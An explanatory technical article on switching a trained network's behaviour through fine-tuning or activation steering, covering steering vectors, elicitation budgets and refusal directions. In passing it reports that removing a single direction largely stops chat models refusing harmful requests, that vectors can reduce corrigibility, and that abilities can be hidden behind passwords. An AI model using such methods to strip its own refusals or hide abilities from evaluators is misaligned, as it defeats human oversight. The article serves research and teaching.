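# Switching the behavioural mode of a trained neural network by fine-tuning or activation steering

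## What are a behavioural mode, a capability and a fixed network?

Fine-tuning and activation steering are two ways to change the behaviour of a neural network that has finished its main training. Fine-tuning trains the network a little further, on a much smaller set of examples or rewards. Steering leaves the trained network unchanged, but an engineer adds a list of numbers to its internal calculations while it runs. Either method can change behaviour a great deal with little effort. It is often unclear whether the network has gained an ability, lost one, or switched between two behaviours that were available all along.

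In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) changed how Qwen 3 32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, described itself without retraining it. They instructed the model to act as a software debugger and asked for its name. Its reply began "My name is Qwen" and described a large language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. They then added a vector (a list of numbers with a direction and a length) partway through the model's calculations and repeated the instruction and question. The model now called itself "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. With a larger vector in the same direction, it spoke as a character called C-17 who prayed to a god of the code.

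### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The "32B" in Qwen's name means that it has roughly 32 billion weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. If the network were a spreadsheet, the weights would be the formulas and the activations would be the values calculated from the data someone types in. Alex Carter came from a change to the activations, while the weights stayed the same.

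The calculation runs through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen 3 32B. Models of this kind are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description of them that most work on steering relies on. The network first turns each token into a vector. Attention layers then move information between token positions, and layers of a second type, called MLP layers, process each position by itself. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back:

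$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the vector at one token position before layer $k$, and $f_k$ is what that layer computes (an attention layer also uses the vectors at earlier positions). The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the network converts it into scores for the next token. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

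Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this output stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector that an engineer adds at a middle layer becomes part of the same sum, which later layers take as input.

### What "fixed" covers

Here, a fixed network is one whose architecture does not change, meaning that it keeps the same layers, layer sizes and connections. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the interventions possible on such a network by where they act. Prompting and steering both leave the weights unchanged. A prompt changes the input, and the activations differ only because the text does. Steering changes the activations directly, producing a state that the weights would not have produced from that input. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves but keeps the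 architecture.

Ostermann and colleagues compare the weights to a landscape and the processing of an input to a path across it. A prompt changes where the path starts, steering pushes it sideways along the way, and fine-tuning reshapes the landscape. The analogy is loose, but it illustrates one practical difference. A fine-tuned network processes the same input differently without any intervention while it runs.

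The most common cheap form of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, sits a little awkwardly in this scheme. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product the network adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, so 25 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they hold 80,000 numbers, about a third of one per cent as many. Deleting them restores $W$ exactly. The original weights stay fixed in storage, but the network runs with different weights, so LoRA counts as fine-tuning. It also preserves the wiring, because $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. Adapters, an older method, change the wiring by inserting small new modules between the layers. Both methods freeze the original weights, so "we froze the base model" can describe either one.

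Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as easy to reverse and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. This is a fair guide for engineers, but it should be treated carefully as evidence about modes. Anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can reload them, and removing a steering vector restores the original computation by construction, whether or not the network could already produce the altered behaviour.

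### Modes and capabilities

A behavioural mode is a consistent way of responding across many inputs that a network can enter or leave without learning or losing an ability. Identifying one therefore requires evidence both that the responses are consistent and that the network's abilities stay the same when it enters or leaves the mode.

One strange reply doesn't show that a network behaves consistently in a new way. To test steering away from the usual assistant character, Lu and colleagues combined 50 roles with four instructions for each and five questions about identity, which makes a thousand combinations. Tests are also needed to check that what should have stayed the same did. When Lu and colleagues tried a related intervention, which keeps activations within the assistant's usual range, they also measured instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.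 If an intervention made Qwen answer as Alex Carter but also ruined its arithmetic, part of its effect would be damage. Lu and colleagues write of a "default Assistant mode", and Alex Carter looks like a second mode, but two printed replies can't establish that.

A capability, unlike a mode, is what a network can do under the best elicitation tried within a stated budget of prompts, samples or training. A sample is one run of the model on a prompt, and repeated runs give different replies because software picks each token partly by chance. Qwen did not give its real name when it had the persona of Alex Carter, but this does not show that it had lost the ability to do so.

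Without the budget, the word "can" means almost nothing. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, observe that a language model assigns some probability above zero to a great many token sequences, so strictly it can produce almost any answer. They instead ask what a model can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of solving a problem: one close to zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one, above which the model solves the problem reliably. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires the average score over many questions and prompts to stay well above a baseline and to hold up under small changes of wording, which excludes lucky successes.

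Elicitation brings out an ability that the network already has, while teaching gives it a new one. Li and Liu use "creation" to mean much the same as teaching. The training method alone does not determine which occurs. Training on worked examples can elicit an ability if the model already produces such answers occasionally, or teach one if the examples contain something new to it. Training on rewards can also do either.

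Definitions differ on whether fine-tuning can elicit a capability the model already has. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, allow that fine-tuning may also elicit. Their convention is more useful, because a handful of training examples may only show the model which task to perform. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "A simple addition problem" are all correct responses. One example is enough to show which kind of answer is expected, and it would be odd to say that this example had taught the model to add.

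### Why a test score cannot settle the matter

An invented example shows how much depends on the budget. A test consists of 100 strings, each made by picking ten letters at random and enciphering them by a fixed rule. The task is to recover the original letters. Network A can apply the rule, but it usually responds with a remark about gibberish, and only one reply in a thousand contains the right decoding. Network B has not learned the rule at all and can only guess, with a chance of about one in 141 trillion of being right. The table gives the number of strings each network would be expected to decode, to the nearest whole number.

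| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one reply per string | 0 | 0 |
| Plain prompt, 1,000 replies per string, any correct one counts | 63 | 0 |
| Better prompt, one reply | 2 | 0 |
| Better prompt, 100 replies, any correct one counts | 87 | 0 |
| Short training on rewards, one reply | 96 | 0 |
| Training on 50,000 worked decodings, one reply | 96 | 96 |

The second row gives the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, which is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63 per cent. We assume that the better prompt (for example, "recover the original letters and output nothing else") raises network A's rate to one reply in fifty. A prompt that spelled out the cipher might let network B succeed as well, because it would supply what B lacked. A budget therefore has to specify what the prompts may contain as well as how many there are.

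The fifth row follows from a formula that Li and Liu use. Much training on rewards carries a penalty for moving away from the original model, and for a given prompt $x$ its ideal end point gives a reply $y$ the probability

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let a correct reply earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct reply by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. For network A this turns one in a thousand into 96 per cent, assuming that the effect carries over to the strings in the test. Network B gets the same multiplication and ends at roughly one in six billion. A jump from 0 to 96 looks like the arrival of a new ability, and yet in network A the training did nothing except make an existing reply more common.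 Li and Liu call this tail reweighting and warn that people easily mistake it for creation.

The first and last rows alone do not distinguish the two networks, since both start at 0 and end at 96 after training on the same data. Donoway and colleagues point out more generally that a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical zero-shot performance (performance with no worked examples in the prompt), and that accuracy or loss (the error that training reduces) may then improve with more data in either case. The required answer format can also distort the score. If a test accepts only replies of the form "The answer is X", a model that gives a bare X scores nothing until it learns the phrase, and its score then jumps for reasons largely unrelated to the task.

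The line between elicitation and teaching also depends on how many samples are allowed. Network A seems to lack the ability when sampled once per string, but plainly has it when sampled a thousand times. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct way to measure it, and hold that what a model can reach depends on the model, the sampling method, the test and the computing power allowed. The distinction is still not arbitrary, because no practical number of samples would be enough for network B to show the ability. But the claim that "the model already had the ability" is incomplete without the number of samples allowed.

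Researchers therefore look for evidence beyond the score. They check whether the old behaviour returns after they remove the vector or briefly retrain the network, and whether the network's other abilities held up. They run control interventions, such as adding a random vector of equal length or training on data with shuffled labels, to test whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities behind a password, so they knew which abilities the networks had before trying to elicit them. Researchers can also sample the original network repeatedly to see whether a supposedly new behaviour already occurred occasionally. Donoway and colleagues estimate how much information the training had to supply, which should be little if the network already had the ability.

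## How does adding a vector to the activations change what a model does?

Lu and colleagues turned Qwen into Alex Carter using a vector that pointed away from the usual assistant character. Researchers usually obtain such a vector by running the model under two contrasting conditions, averaging its activations in each, and subtracting the second average from the first. Adding the vector to the activations while the model runs pushes them towards the first condition, and subtracting it pushes them towards the second.

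### Building a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, described a version of this method that much later work adopted. They applied it to chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family and to seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). Their data were questions with two possible answers, A and B, only one of which showed the behaviour. They gave the model each question twice, once with each letter at the end, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all $n$ questions:

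$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the text with the letter that shows the behaviour, and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation for the text with the other letter. The two texts differ only in that letter, so the subtraction cancels most of what the activations encode about the topic. The letter that shows the behaviour must sometimes be A and sometimes B, or the vector would also capture the difference between the letters. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise further. An older method, activation addition, used one pair of prompts and was less reliable.

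The next choice is which layer to add the vector to. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted the vector at each layer in turn and measured how much the answers to 50 new questions changed. In the 7-billion-weight model, the effect was largest at and around layer 13 of 32. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, repeated the search on four models of about that size. In three of them, the best layers were between a third and halfway through the network, but in Qwen2.5 7B they were about two-thirds of the way through, so the best layer in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another.

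The strength is the number that multiplies the vector. It is hard to interpret by itself because the typical length of activations differs between layers and models. Adding a vector of length 5 changes activations of length 100 only slightly, but it would greatly change activations of length 5. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

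Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering worked less well on sycophancy. The probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Vectors computed from the base version of Llama 2 7B, before chat training, also steered the chat version, which suggests that chat training left the directions largely unchanged.

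Sampling makes replies vary from run to run, so a difference between steered and unsteered text may not come from the vector. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids this by having the software always pick the most probable token. It also includes a run at strength zero, which should reproduce the original responses. Any difference in that run comes from the software or the copy of the weights rather than the vector.

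### Adding, removing and setting

Engineers can do more with a direction than add it. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1. The dot product $h \cdot v$ then gives the coordinate of an activation $h$ along $v$, meaning how far it extends in that direction. Three operations change this coordinate:

$$\text{add: } h + av \qquad \text{remove: } h - (h \cdot v)v \qquad \text{set: } h - (h \cdot v)v + tv$$

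Take $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, so the coordinate is 2, and let $a$ and $t$ both be 3. The table also shows an activation that starts on the other side, at $(-4, 1)$.

| Operation | Starting from (2, 1) | Starting from (−4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | (5, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Remove | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Set to 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The other entry stays at 1 throughout, because all three operations change only the component along $v$. Adding moves both activations by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same, and one still has a negative component along $v$. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this as an objection to contrastive activation addition. The method does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the steering strength alone does not determine the result.

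Setting the coordinate, also called clamping, fixes that problem, and researchers have used it to look for abilities deliberately hidden in a model. Removing is the special case with $t = 0$, which may not be a neutral value. If ordinary inputs give coordinates between 4 and 6, an activation with a coordinate of 0 is unusual, and odd behaviour afterwards might come from that.

### A constant push is a change of bias

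Many of the calculations in a network have the form $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$, the bias, is a list of numbers added whatever the input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a steering vector to the output amounts to changing the bias:

$$(Wx + b) + av = Wx + (b + av)$$

Storing $b + av$ as the new bias (with $b = 0$ if the calculation has none) would give the same outputs without intervening while the model runs. This works only if the same vector is added at every token position. Panickssery and colleagues did not steer the prompt, and a permanent change of bias would also have altered how the model processed it. Removing and setting cannot be done by changing the bias, because the amount they subtract depends on $h$.

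So steering and fine-tuning are more alike than the difference between activations and weights suggests, though they differ in size. For a calculation with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, half as many as the smallest possible LoRA trains.

The equation adds the same vector for every question, so the vector cannot contain the answers. If a steered model gives a thousand different and fitting replies to a thousand questions, the differences between them must come from the existing weights and the prompts. This supports the view that steering changes the network's mode by selecting among things it can already do. It is not proof, because later layers are nonlinear, and a constant shift can change what they compute in ways that are hard to predict.

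### Why a steady push can have a sudden effect

As the strength increases, behaviour often changes slowly at first and then all at once. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this with log-odds. If a behaviour has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number: zero at 50 per cent, negative below and positive above. They assume that the network represents a concept, such as a persona, along a direction, and that the log-odds of the concept rise in proportion to the coordinate. Steering with strength $a$ then adds a fixed amount per unit:

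$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = L_0 + ka$$

where $L_0$ is the starting value and $k$ measures how effective the vector is. Suppose $L_0$ is −6 and $k$ is 3. At strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 the probability of the behaviour is 0.2, 5, 50, 95 and 99.8 per cent. The first unit of strength has almost no visible effect, and the next two take the behaviour from rare to nearly certain, although each unit moved the log-odds by the same 3.

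A smooth internal change can produce a sudden change in behaviour, so a sudden change is weak evidence that the network contains a two-position switch. The account also explains why the same vector can transform the reply to one prompt and leave the reply to another unchanged. Prompts differ in $L_0$, so they cross the halfway point at different steering strengths.

In this account, examples in the prompt also add to the log-odds, by an amount that grows more slowly than their number. Bigelow and colleagues tested the combination of examples and steering on Llama 3.1 8B, using five personas that the model rarely adopts, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They asked the model whether it would make various statements, with up to 128 earlier questions and answers in the prompt as examples, and varied the steering strength. They fitted the formula to the results at some strengths and used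 it to predict the results at others, with an average correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual results. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed for the model to adopt a persona at a given strength (correlation 0.97).

Those figures are impressive, but they are averages over many prompts and measure a choice between two answers. The account also holds only within a range of steering strengths, beyond which behaviour stops following the curve. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct, one of the other models tested.

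Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, look at single tokens and find a different pattern. They analyse a simplified network in which each concept is a set of tokens. It follows from their definitions that steering changes the probability of a token $z$ to

$$p_a(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{aM(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the token is after text that contains the concept than after text that does not. This has the same form as the formula for training on rewards, with $M$ in place of the reward. In this simplified network, steering makes existing continuations more or less common and creates none.

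For example, a model might choose the greeting "Hello" with probability 95 per cent, "Ahoy" with 4 and "Arr" with 1, and a pirate vector might have $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2 for these tokens. At strength 2, "Ahoy" rises to 16 per cent and "Arr" to 30. At strength 4, "Ahoy" falls to 7 per cent because "Arr" rises to 90, and at strength 6 "Arr" reaches 99. The total probability of a pirate greeting rises steadily, but most individual tokens rise and then fall, until the model almost always chooses the token with the highest $M$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that experiments on eleven language models supported their theory. They acknowledge that real concepts are not sets of tokens, but the collapse onto a few words would help to explain why heavily steered models repeat themselves.

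### Which behaviours steer well

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five groups. They built each vector from five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or something neutral, each combined with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also prompted the same model to adopt the behaviours. The table gives the average scores for how strongly the replies showed the behaviour in four of the groups.

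| Group | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned conduct | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth group, points of style, were mixed. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than a prompt. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that a role such as Marie Curie requires. However, the network played public figures well when prompted (last column of the table), so it had the knowledge and the vector failed to elicit it. Failing to produce a behaviour by steering is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the ability.

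The ranking of the groups is also less settled than it looks in the table. When Bas and Novak varied the strength from 1 to 20, archetypes and points of style reached the highest peaks, though public figures still did worst. They used one model and one layer, and another layer might suit the weaker groups better. They found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well a vector worked and the distance between its positive and negative examples. With a larger set of examples, they could steer the vegan persona more strongly before quality collapsed.

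The main drawback of steering was lower-quality replies. As the steering strength increased, the target behaviour peaked at a low or moderate value and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. Some of those trials may have used strengths that no engineer would choose, but the averages still show how easily a reply can score well for persona and yet be incoherent or irrelevant.

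Xu and colleagues separately measure how steering changes which answer a model prefers and how readily it produces a proper answer at all, which they call utility. They take two matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and compute the probability the model gives each. The ratio of the two probabilities measures preference, and their sum measures utility. As the steering strength increased, the log-odds of the preferred answer first rose linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near strength zero and declined in both directions. Scaling LoRA updates and direct weight changes up and down produced curves of much the same shape. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline in utility to activations leaving the region typical of training, which raises the separate question of whether a steered state resembles any the model reaches without steering.

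### Is refusal a single direction?

All this work assumes that one direction is enough to control a behaviour. Refusal is the best-studied test of this assumption. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that in each chat model tested, a single vector seemed to control whether the model refused a request. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing the activations' component along it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The paper described the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

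However, models refuse requests for many reasons, including harmful content, missing information, and tasks that a language model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and related behaviour. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

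Yet adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests, and their refusals of harmless ones rose in step. The choice of direction changed how they refused, with one producing appeals to policy and another requests for clarification. The kinds of refusal also differed when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the non-safety categories. A direction averaged over all eleven kinds affected every kind, so they must overlap to some extent.

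*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tests whether such overlap arises simply because prompts written to the same template produce similar activations, whatever the model does with them. It compares matched sets of prompts in six models. At every layer, the activations for prompts that led to the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than those for their matched controls, so shared wording cannot account for whatever the two kinds of refusal have in common.

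In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, with further directions adding little. In Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, one direction was enough to control the refusals that safety training produces, which agrees with the 2024 claim. Different extraction methods gave different vectors that worked about equally well, so the phrase "the refusal direction" is misleading even when one direction is enough.

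Five directions were not enough to stop refusal in general. Wang and colleagues tested this mainly by telling the model in the prompt to decline every request. In Llama the refusals persisted, and in Qwen they weakened but the text lost coherence. Part of the contrast with safety refusals may come from the method, since the safety directions came from comparing harmful with harmless requests, and the general ones from comparing refusing with helpful replies to the same request. The test may also involve instruction-following, because the model was told to refuse.

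On present evidence, the 2024 claim holds for safety refusals in the models tested, but not for refusal as a whole. Joad and colleagues' results also show why controlling a behaviour with one vector is poor evidence that the behaviour has a single internal cause. Eleven distinct directions acted like one control, so someone who tried only one would have seen no sign of the others.

### What steering costs other abilities

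A steering vector can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and judged the effect small. Llama 2 13B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But they had cut each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.5. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which did the most damage, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

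Raj describes the trade-off with a "behaviour–capability frontier", the largest change in behaviour that steering can achieve for each permitted loss of capability. He used the same seven behaviours as Panickssery and colleagues and steered four models in both directions, for 56 cases in total. He chose the layer only by its effect on behaviour. He then tried strengths between −2 and 2 and kept the most effective one that stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of lost accuracy on each of three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). A strength qualified only if the pessimistic end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss was within the limit. If none qualified, he left the model unsteered.

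Raj then fixed every choice and tested the vectors on new questions, without retrying any that failed. To pass, a vector had to again change the behaviour and stay within the budget.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Survived on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 vectors still had the intended effect on behaviour on new questions, but most failed on capability. Raj notes that some of those failures may be statistical. Suppose that steering changes whether the model is right on 5 per cent of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy then reaches about 1.1 points below zero, so the vector fails a budget of 1 point even though the true loss is zero.

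Raj also compared the vectors with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors made by randomly swapping the positive and negative labels before averaging, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answers by 0.124 on average, while each kind of control had an average effect close to zero, so size and general disruption cannot explain the result. The comparison with swapped labels was the least clear-cut, with the real vector beating nearly all of its 20 controls in about 72 per cent of cases. This is probably because random swapping rarely cancels the true direction completely, so some controls still contain part of it.

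The frontier limits losses only in the abilities that were tested. With the vectors chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. That figure is rough, because Raj used only 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear fall individually. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63 per cent, and rose more when the steering was stronger.

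Steering worked less reliably on free-form answers than on multiple choice. A judge model scored the free-form answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Sycophancy scored 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added, as intended. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. If steering in either direction makes a model hallucinate more, some of the effect is probably damage to the model. Damage may also explain part of one of Bas and Novak's most striking results, in which they raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points relative to prompting but the model's coherence roughly halved.

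Since a change of mode doesn't remove abilities, a clean switch of persona should leave arithmetic intact, but a lower score does not prove damage. The vector may be interfering with the calculation, or the persona may answer sums carelessly or decline to do them. Removing the vector restores the score in both cases, so this doesn't distinguish them. A better test is to keep the vector in place and try harder to elicit the arithmetic, with clearer instructions, worked examples or more samples. If the model then answers correctly while keeping the persona, it still had the ability, and the low score was due to the persona.

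## Does steering put a model into one of its own natural states?

A steered model may keep all its abilities and still be in a state that no ordinary text would produce. If behavioural modes belong to the network, a vector that switches one on should put the model in a state it can also reach without steering. A change in the output does not establish this, because the vector may have changed something the model uses in later computation, or it may have pushed the later layers towards a particular output.

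Adding a column of numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the running total is 40 and someone changes it to 50. The final sum will be 10 too high, but it will still depend on the remaining numbers. If someone instead forces the answer to be 90, the remaining numbers no longer matter. A single sum may not distinguish the two kinds of interference, because the altered total might also lead to 90, but changing the remaining numbers will show whether the answer still depends on them.

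### Editing a running state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, applied this kind of test to language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to read a series of moves and track the resulting three-bit state. Counting the moves of each kind is enough to work out the two "visible" bits, but the "hidden" bit also depends on the order of the moves. The rules for updating the state came from two eight-element mathematical groups, $Q_8$ and $D_8$. $D_8$ describes the ways of turning and flipping a square card, where reversing the order of a quarter turn and a flip changes the result.

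The model wrote out the whole state after every move, so the hidden bit appeared in its text as a token. Shih and colleagues changed the layer-12 activations at that token without changing the token. As in ordinary steering, they added the difference between the average activations for states with opposite hidden bits, but they restricted it to 16 directions in a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. After the edit, the text might give the hidden bit as 1 while the activations encoded 0. If the model computes from the edited activations, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

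In one example, a state has visible bits 00 and hidden bit 1, and the edit changes the hidden bit to 0. Two of the possible moves, Q and W, undo each other. Starting from 00, both flip the first visible bit. With the simplest labelling of the states, Q keeps the hidden bit and W flips it.

| Next move | Result from the printed state (00, 1) | Result from the edited state (00, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Q | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
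| W | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |

If the model computes from the edited state, it should give a hidden bit of 0 after move Q and 1 after move W. It would give 0 after both moves if the edit merely pushed the output towards 0.

The next hidden bit matched the edited state in 80 per cent of cases for $Q_8$ and 91 per cent for $D_8$. Control edits, made in 16 random directions or outside the chosen 16, produced a match in about 2 per cent of cases, because the model kept following the printed state. In the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the move. The model's answer matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points for $Q_8$ and 68 for $D_8$.

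They also copied in activations from another sequence, where the same state had led to a different answer. The model followed the move in its own prompt 80 per cent of the time for $Q_8$ and 90 per cent for $D_8$, so the edit did not simply import the other sequence's answer. In a second model, Mistral 7B, agreement with the edited state was 93 and 94 per cent.

Shih and colleagues call the editable value a register, and fine-tuning on written-out states made it usable. The original Qwen model stayed at chance in the editing test, as did a version trained on the same moves with only the final answers. For $D_8$, a simple classifier could predict the next hidden bit from the original model's activations with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Information can therefore be readable in the activations without the model using it as a register.

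In these tests, Shih and colleagues supplied a correct written trace up to the edit. Among correct traces that the model wrote itself, the edit redirected the next step in 66 per cent of cases for $Q_8$ and 90 per cent for $D_8$, and the final answer followed the edited state in 72 and 85 per cent respectively. This does not necessarily mean that the edit's internal effect persists, because the model writes down the altered state at the next step and can then work from its own text.

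A hidden bit is one value in a calculation, which is much narrower than a behavioural mode, but the same test can apply to modes. If a vector has changed the model's state, the model should respond to each later input in the way the new state requires.

### Do function vectors recreate a natural state?

A prompt can teach a model a task by example. For instance, it can pair "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", then end with a new English word. A function vector is a summary of such a task. To build one, researchers find the attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) that contribute most to the model doing the task, and average their outputs over many prompts. Adding the vector to the model's activations often makes it do the task even when the prompt has no usable examples.

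Shih and colleagues first tried this method on the $Q_8$ task. Their vectors produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of new cases, compared with 80 per cent for editing the register. But the vectors changed the activations by about twice as much as the register edit did, and only 6 to 13 per cent of the squared length of their change lay in the register's 16 directions. The two interventions had similar effects on behaviour but changed the activations quite differently, although later layers might still have converted one change into the other.

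Ordinary language tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so Shih and colleagues could not repeat the full test on them. Instead, they tested whether a function vector recreates the activation the model has when it does the task naturally. If it does, transplanting that natural activation should make the model do the task, and so should adding a vector no larger than the natural change.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English into Spanish, with 64 new questions for each task. Each question had two prompts, one with ten correct examples and one with the same answers shuffled among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". All the interventions started from the shuffled prompt. The score was the increase in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

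As a reference, Shih and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every layer after it. As expected, both models then preferred the right answer on all 64 questions, because the last replacement supplies the activation that the model converts into its next token. The table shows the effect of intervening at a single layer, as a share of the reference gain.

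| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Direction of the natural change, same length as the full vector | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 61.3% | 8.5% |
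| Another task's function vector, same length | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random direction, same length | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The transplant and the natural-sized vector both did almost nothing. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural change is the difference between the two prompts' activations, which is much smaller than the activations themselves. Some effective vectors are long even compared with the activations. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) cites one nearly ten times as long as the residual stream it was added to. Smaller pushes can also affect a model. In the same work, the largest push that kept Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on a multiplication task within 5 percentage points was 1 per cent of the residual stream's length.

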